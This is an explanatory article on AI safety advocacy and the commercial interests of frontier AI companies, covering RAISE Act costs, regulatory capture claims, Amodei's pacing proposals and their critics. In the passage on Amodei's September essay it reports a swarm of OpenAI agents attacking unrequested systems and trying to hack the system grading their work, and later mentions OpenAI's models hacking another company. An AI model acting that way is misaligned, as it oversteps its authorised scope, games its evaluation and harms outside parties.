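# AI safety advocacy and the commercial interests of AI companies

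## Why regulating AI can cost AI companies money

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments or companies to adopt measures against serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). For example, New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, covers risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law covers such risks if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

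Many of the people who warn about harms from AI work for the companies that build the most capable systems, used to work for them, or take funding from people who do. The companies also advise lawmakers on the rules, and they stand to lose money under some rules and gain it under others. Observers disagree about how far to trust the companies. Some think safety-minded people do the most good by working with the companies and inside them. Others favour light, uniform national rules, and a third group hopes for pressure from people who are independent of the companies.

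Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their investors pay for the computing power and expect a return. Some investors are also business partners. According to *Martin Cid Magazine*, Amazon and Google each committed billions to Anthropic and tied their own cloud and AI plans to its models. Safety staff at the developers test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep them under control. Advocacy groups campaign for rules or slower AI development. One such group, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research examine models and company practices, often with access that the developer has to grant. State lawmakers in California and New York have passed laws aimed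 at frontier developers, and Congress could override them with a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption.

### What each kind of rule costs

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Requiring one adds little cost because the major developers had already written them voluntarily, as the New York State Senate notes in its findings. The greater cost comes from legally requiring companies to follow their frameworks. Under the RAISE Act, the state attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that departs from its own framework, so managers can no longer drop a promise without legal risk. This gives companies a reason to promise less and use vaguer wording. Publishing a framework may also reveal useful information to rivals, though the Act lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe and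 justify the redactions.

Companies file incident reports to tell a regulator that something has gone badly wrong. New York gives them 72 hours to file and California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide for developers by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The company loses control over when the government hears of a failure, and officials may pass the report on to the attorney general. Customers won't necessarily find out, because New York exempts these reports from public-records requests.

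A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its framework or the law, takes staff time, exposes secrets that may be valuable, and adds delay if a release has to wait for the auditor. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), argues that developers may increasingly hold back their strongest systems for internal use, partly for competitive gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on governments to make every frontier developer admit evaluators with access like an employee's, which would let them see the systems a company most wants to hide.

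Liability rules let people sue for compensation when they are harmed. Unless the law caps damages, the amount a company could owe grows with the harm. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The RAISE Act, however, gives private citizens no new right to sue.

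AI companies can lose customers when there are limits on how their models may be used. Anthropic imposed such limits on itself by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Nolan writes, President Trump announced an order barring federal agencies from using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that other customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute. If a law had imposed the same limits on every developer, Anthropic would still have lost the work, but no competitor could have taken it.

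A rule might make a company wait before it trains a model, releases one, or uses one to help build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for speed limits on AI that improves AI. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Stix and colleagues explain that even a short wait would matter to developers because, once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the company with the best model improves fastest, and a modest lead can grow until nobody can close it.

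### A delay set against a fine

Suppose a new model would bring its developer a hypothetical $20 billion a year in sales, and a rule delays its release by 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. The developer would lose $20 billion × 75/365, or about $4.1 billion, in sales. The loss would be about $3.3 billion for a 60-day delay and $4.9 billion for a 90-day delay.

The true loss could be smaller, since some customers would keep paying for the older model during the delay, or larger, if customers switch to a rival and stay there. This calculation applies only to delays that postpone sales. Amodei's proposal would stop a company from using a new model to improve later ones, so it would cost the company money later, when the next model is delayed.

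The RAISE Act caps a first penalty at $1 million, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even for the smallest of these companies, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $127,000 a minute. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

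The RAISE Act does not require a 75-day wait. If a legislature did require one, and the only penalty were a fine of that size, obeying the rule would cost the company in the example about 4,000 times as much as breaking it. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws would narrow the gap by an amount that is hard to guess.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

The financial effect of delaying a release changes when a rival has to wait as well. In an example with invented figures, two equal companies, A and B, are each about to release a $20 billion model. Waiting costs a company $4 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses another $6 billion in sales to the other. Each hurried release by either company also risks an accident that would hurt both through lawsuits or a public backlash, and each company estimates its own expected loss at $5 billion per hurried release.

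| Result for each company, $ billion (invented) | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 16, B 16 | A 5, B 21 |
| A proceeds | A 21, B 5 | A 10, B 10 |

Company A does better by proceeding whether company B waits (21 against 16) or proceeds (10 against 5). B faces the same choice, so both proceed and get 10, although each would have got 16 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law that makes everyone wait raises each company's payoff from 10 to 16, which is why a company can refuse to slow down alone and still campaign for a law that slows it down.

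This result depends on the accident. Without it, two companies that proceed get 20 each, while two that wait still get 16 each. Managers who think the danger is small, or who expect other people to bear the damage, will see the same law as a loss and oppose it.

A and B could not safely agree to hold back their products, because such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

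Anthropic's own conduct only partly fits the table. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic did slow down somewhat, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Still, 14 days is well short of 60 to 90, and Reuters took the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up.

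A less flattering reason to want a rule for everyone is that it may hurt rivals more. Compliance has fixed costs. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year (another invented figure), they would take 10% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter pace. A company that already has the evaluators and paperwork would pay even less. If a rule costs company A $1 billion and company B $5 billion, and $3 billion worth of B's customers move to A as a result, A comes out $2 billion ahead even if the rule never prevents an accident. Making every company wait equally long can also help the leader, because it can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

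Lawmakers can soften the effect on small rivals with thresholds like the $500 million one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds imperfect but necessary. It also says that aligning state laws with one another is critical to reducing developers' compliance burdens. So a company that sells in every state might save money under a single national rule, even a fairly strict one.

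### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes this line and applies it to technology companies. A few firms gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while most members of the public each lose too little to fight it. Regulators who lack expertise also turn to the industry for it. Dickinson expects new AI-specific laws to entrench the big companies and prefers to rely on courts and general law. This prediction is based on theory and older technologies, and any particular AI law could turn out differently.

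People level the charge at companies that fight rules. SB 1047, a California safety bill, drew major lobbying campaigns from the tech industry before the governor vetoed it, as MultiState, a government-relations firm, recalls. If the lobbying caused the veto, the industry got the regulation it wanted, which was none. (Stigler wrote about rules that industries obtain, so this stretches the theory a little.)

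Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a piece for the conservative magazine National Review, describes him as asking the government to impose his own proposals on all frontier companies. Some safety advocates have also criticized Anthropic, complaining that a leaked bill it drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company agreed to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

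A company can be accused of self-interest whether it supports or opposes a rule, so its position is weak evidence of its motives. Better evidence is how much the rule would cost the company compared with its rivals, and whether the company would still support the rule if those costs were reversed.

### Pay in shares

Safety staff have a financial stake in their employer when it pays them partly in shares. Researchers with the right skills are scarce, and a stock-market listing gives Anthropic publicly traded stock to pay them with, as *Martin Cid Magazine* points out. Employees typically earn such shares over several years, and the shares they have already earned are called vested equity.

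A hypothetical employee with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have held $830,000 of stock at the November 2026 listing price of $83. In early trading on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, the price reached $98.85, up about 8% on the day, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That day's rise would have added about $73,000 to the value of the employee's shares. Caution therefore does not always push the price down, though one morning's trading cannot separate the effect of the delay from other influences on investors.

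Suppose the employee's tests suggest that a release should wait, and the employee expects the news to lower the share price by 10%. Reporting the results honestly would cost the employee nearly $99,000. This is a conflict of interest, which means that someone's money, job or access could bias a judgment that others trust them to make. The conflict exists whether or not the judgment is biased. Owning shares can also give someone a reason to be careful, because a disaster might make the shares worthless, but that reason is weaker for someone who can sell first or who expects the damage to fall mostly on outsiders.

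Anthropic has tried to keep financial interests out of some top-level decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by "financially disinterested" trustees, that can elect most of the board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the stock lower. A lower price would also reduce the value of the safety staff's shares. Employees who leave may still have a conflict of interest, because those who keep their shares gain or lose with the price and may fear losing the shares if they speak out.

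## The case for working with and inside the companies

Some safety researchers accept shares in a frontier developer, and the resulting conflict of interest, because they think they can reduce the danger more from inside the company than from outside. One of them, Carlsmith, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) why he was leaving a large charitable funder to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. In passages that readers quoted in the discussion under the post, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway because he thought the job might be the best way he could help, and because he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic.

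### The argument in steps

Anthropic's leaders and the researchers who join frontier developers rely on five claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any one careful company takes part.
2. Researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe.
3. A careful company at the front of the field can set standards that competitors copy.
4. Revenue from AI products pays for safety work.
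5. Lawmakers listen to a company that asks them to regulate it.

All five claims are empirical. The conclusion that careful people should take part also requires the moral judgment that people may help build something dangerous if their involvement reduces the total danger.

The claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway is a forecast. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that if careful developers held back, the world would lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian powers would get it instead. His company has argued that if one lab paused alone, the pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. This forecast is hard to test unless a leading developer stops. It also concerns one company acting alone, and governments might be able to stop all the companies together.

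In defending the need for access, Amodei says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares using those models to study such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. This supports giving safety researchers access to the best models, but they don't have to be employees, since an outside evaluator with enough access could run many of the same experiments.

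Amodei calls the spread of good standards the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence, because he is describing his own company's success and doesn't name the practices or the rivals.

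There is some public evidence too. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports his observation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their safety frameworks voluntarily. In September, Anthropic promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. Two and a half hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post that "we will do the same" (reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). The order of events suggests that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. However, Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks, and it is easier to promise evaluators access than to provide it.

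Anthropic's revenue lets it employ enough technical staff to move some of them when priorities change. Parekh reports that dozens of people from the teams that make its models more capable had switched to alignment, security and safeguards by the end of November, and that over 100 more were following. Reuters reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A small charity could not do work on that scale. But the same revenue pays for more capable models, so the total spent on safety matters less than whether safety work keeps up with the danger they pose.

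### Amodei's 2026 proposals

Amodei spent much of 2026 asking for regulation. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

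On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

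Under his plan, each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, as some banks have government supervisors working among their staff. Companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of three rival developers backed Dario Amodei the same day. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed soon afterwards, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz suggests that they may also have acted out of self-interest, since putting safety first in public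 may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI.

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that officials could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.

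The two remaining proposals concern speed. An agency could lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones. The law would also set capability thresholds and bar companies from training or deploying models beyond them unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

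Some of the policies Amodei supports would cost Anthropic money. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys AI legislation should still be open to lawsuits. Other policies would help Anthropic commercially. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Both measures would hold back Chinese competitors, whether or not they improve safety.

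*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

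Lawmakers have shown little sign of listening so far. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and if they pass a law, it will be hard to separate Anthropic's influence from the influence of voters who were already unhappy about AI.

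The plan might also gain less time than its supporters hope. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect of each delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would gain only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime. These are middle values from very wide ranges.

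Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, while Amodei expects one or two years to help a great deal. If Lifland is right, the United States can't slow down for long enough without an international agreement, because its lead over China is much too short. Amodei accepts that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

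### Making safety profitable

A more commercial version of the argument depends less on good intentions. Its supporters think companies act on safety when danger costs them money, through lawsuits, fines, departing staff or nervous investors, and conclude that safety will improve fastest when it is profitable. Their model is cybersecurity, where break-ins became expensive and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks built large businesses by preventing them.

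Some recent cases fit this pattern. Elon Musk's company xAI restricted the image generator in its chatbot, Grok, after people had used it to make sexualized pictures of real people and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced new safety features after bereaved families sued. Supporters add that a business learns quickly whether anyone wants its product, while charities depend on a few donors. The Future Fund, for example, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months of 2022 and shut down when FTX collapsed.

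In both company cases, though, the pressure came after people had been hurt, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. The comparison with cybersecurity is also imperfect. Companies buy protection from hackers because a break-in hurts the company itself, but an AI disaster could do far more damage than its developer could pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $200 billion (all invented figures). The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $2 billion. A company that cares only about profit would refuse to spend $3 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. Amodei himself thinks that liability isn't enough and that the industry also needs regulation.

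### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to run its "race to the top" on safety. Its rivals then have to keep up in both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He argues in defence that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, as Parekh notes, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei also says that a company in second place can still influence others for the better, though less strongly. Mowshowitz counters that if second place is good enough, Anthropic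 has less reason to lead.

Carlsmith thinks that the good a frontier developer can do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also doesn't think the question settles whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, but this argument doesn't justify the company's existence.

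### "Someone else would build it"

People could use the argument that others will go ahead regardless to excuse almost anything, including selling weapons to a dictator. The argument can also be self-fulfilling, since every company that relies on it gives the others a reason to continue. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for committing himself to the race on these grounds.

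Anthropic's leaders claim more than this. Amodei says that total risk is lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, which a weapons dealer usually can't say. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Outsiders would find that promise easier to trust if they knew what would trigger it. A reader in the discussion of Carlsmith's post quotes an answer from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, including whether other companies would stop too or would laugh and carry on. He said he couldn't name a test result at which he would stop. This may be sensible, but it means that in the most likely kind of emergency, people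 at the company would be judging both the danger and the politics, and nobody outside could say in advance when they should stop.

### What revenue does to judgment

The political scientist David Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei was very worried in September, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Altman, by contrast, said that month that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

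Safety researchers disagree about whether money biases them. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, one reader argued that people who judge a model's safety should avoid the conflict of interest that comes with owning shares. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had almost no influence on their decisions, and that friends, status and the wish to belong were much stronger sources of bias. Another reader objected that people often don't notice what sways them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. If the employee is right, paying safety staff only in cash would remove the smaller bias and leave the larger one.

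Amodei answers that the public shouldn't have to rely on the good judgment of anyone inside a company. Stanton quotes his warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects could put everyone at risk. Karpf had already objected to the September version of this answer because bank supervisors can change what banks do only when the government can impose serious penalties, and Anthropic's evaluators had no such power behind them. The November plan would let the government block a dangerous model. Until Congress passes something like it, the evaluators can report a problem, but the company can decide what to do about it.

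## The case for light and uniform national rules

Amodei's critics in Washington and Silicon Valley want Congress to set light national rules for AI and stop the states from adding their own. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, hold this view. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the two men and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It campaigns for a single national framework. The Trump administration also wants one, and its best-known advocate on the subject is David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI "czar".

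A uniform national law could still be strict. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for federal policy that would override state AI laws, but the company doesn't oppose all rules. Its leaders have since proposed shared limits on superintelligence, and Altman has asked for the government's help with international coordination, which no state could provide. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Anthropic also favours a national standard. The companies and officials disagree mainly about how strict the standard should be and how much the states may add to it.

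### Fifty sets of rules

President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes this and agrees that the decision belongs to Congress. Jung is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation. He points out that lawsuits can remove only one state law at a time, and only if the challenger proves the law unconstitutional.

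Each new set of rules costs a company money because its lawyers have to read the rules, work out whether they apply and file the paperwork. Suppose this costs $100,000 a year per state (an invented figure). Complying in all fifty states would cost $5 million a year, a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue, but only 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. A single national law would cost each company $100,000 a year.

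The real difference is probably smaller, because state laws overlap. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports, for example, also meets California's longer one. Costs rise much faster when laws conflict, as they would if one state required a disclosure that another forbade. Many start-ups would also pay nothing under current state laws on frontier AI, which exempt them from the main duties.

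Supporters of state laws reply that the states acted because Congress didn't. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive. When AI executives visited the White House in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Jung himself thinks Congress is gridlocked and a patchwork seems inevitable. If Congress overrode the states without writing its own rules, the country would have uniformity but no specific law on the dangers of frontier AI.

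### Uncertain harm and the cost of delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. On this view, delay is certain to cause deaths, while the disasters that safety advocates describe may never happen. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic". He favours what he calls "permissionless innovation", in which companies release products without asking the government first and officials address particular risks as needed.

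Early rules can also miss their target. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that several proposed thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability at a later stage of training than lawmakers had in mind. He thinks courts, which adapt the law as real harms appear, often do better than politicians who legislate against hypothetical ones.

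However, preventing a harm can be worth the expense even if the harm is uncertain. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. A catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale harm. The numbers are rough because they are opinions about unprecedented events.

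Suppose a safety rule delays benefits worth $4 billion to the public (again an invented figure). To be worth that cost, the rule would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by four percentage points, say from 10% to 6%. For a $1 trillion disaster, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough. Whether a particular rule is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how well it works, which can't be determined from general arguments about innovation or extinction.

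Ball accepts part of the case for acting early. He writes that if AI agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each one, while the developer might have little obligation to prevent the next. He wants safeguards at the frontier of AI, where new abilities appear first, but he doesn't want a government agency to run them.

### Competition with China

Sacks's warnings about China became more urgent in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. It beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), at roughly 40% lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his reaction: "This is how you lose the AI race." He complained that America was hindering itself with bans on new data centres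 and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves ...".

The argument is strongest against rules that impose long waits, since Amodei accepts that the size of America's lead limits how much it can slow down alone. Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against regulation in general, because Moonshot caught up in coding even though Congress had imposed no safety rules that might have slowed American developers.

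Moonshot also planned to let anyone download and run the model. An American law can't stop a Chinese company from doing this, so strict domestic rules would improve safety less than they seem to. They could still reduce the danger from American models, including those that companies use internally and never release.

In the Fortune column *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) adds that China already has stricter laws than America on labelling AI-generated content. Those laws show that China is willing to regulate AI, but a labelling rule delays developers far less than a wait of two or three months.

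### The capture charge

Sacks also argues that AI safety advocacy serves Anthropic's business. In October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

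The charge, as Kahn explains it, is that Anthropic frightens the public and politicians into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, so that start-ups and open-source developers drop out and it faces less competition. Sacks compares the agency that would enforce the rules to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects AI models to wait in long queues for testing and approval while Chinese developers carry on. Sacks says Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

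When Amodei published his legislative plan in November 2026, Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. Sacks wrote that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building for themselves.

According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also fear that centralized control would empower a small group of gatekeepers. They have commercial interests here too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who builds AI, and a slowdown would reduce demand for those chips.

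Another of Sacks's objections to the September call for a slowdown was that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes it. Any company could slow down alone, but the prisoner's dilemma between rivals and the limits of antitrust law would remain.

President Trump rejected the slowdown more bluntly. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, adding that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,'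 says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). This fits badly with Sacks's charge, because a rule that bankrupts the largest AI companies can't also be their way of getting rid of competitors, although a milder rule might protect them.

Trump's policy has been less consistent than these posts suggest. PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports that he put off signing an order on AI in May because he feared it would weaken America's edge. He issued an order in June, and his administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models that month. In July he suggested further controls after OpenAI's models hacked another company. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that two weeks after the "hoax" posts, he announced the labs' voluntary accord, which includes internal and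 external reviews.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders are not pretending to be afraid. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Sacks himself has conceded that ideology might motivate the company, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. Ball, who also distrusts central regulators, writes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. But sincere people can still propose rules that protect their employer, so the proposed rules still need scrutiny.

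### Would the rules keep out competitors?

A company that wanted to use safety law against its competitors would ask lawmakers to require every developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The application would be slow and cost about the same for a start-up as for a large company. The standards would match the company's existing practices and include duties that developers of downloadable models can't meet, such as monitoring every user.

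California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act look quite different from the regulatory capture story. Neither requires a licence or approval before release. Their heavier duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A start-up with $20 million in revenue doesn't have to write a safety framework, and neither does a bank that customizes a small model for its own staff. The laws do fit the capture story in one respect, because they require frameworks that the largest developers had already written.

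Ball warns that thresholds can cover smaller companies over time. Computing power gets cheaper, so a training run that only the largest companies can afford today may be affordable for a much smaller one in a few years. He would rather base thresholds on the company than on the model. The $500 million revenue test partly does this, although a growing company that crosses the line faces a sudden increase in obligations.

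Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. Clark gave a similar reply in 2025, saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed tying penalties to a company's global revenue, which would cost the largest companies most.

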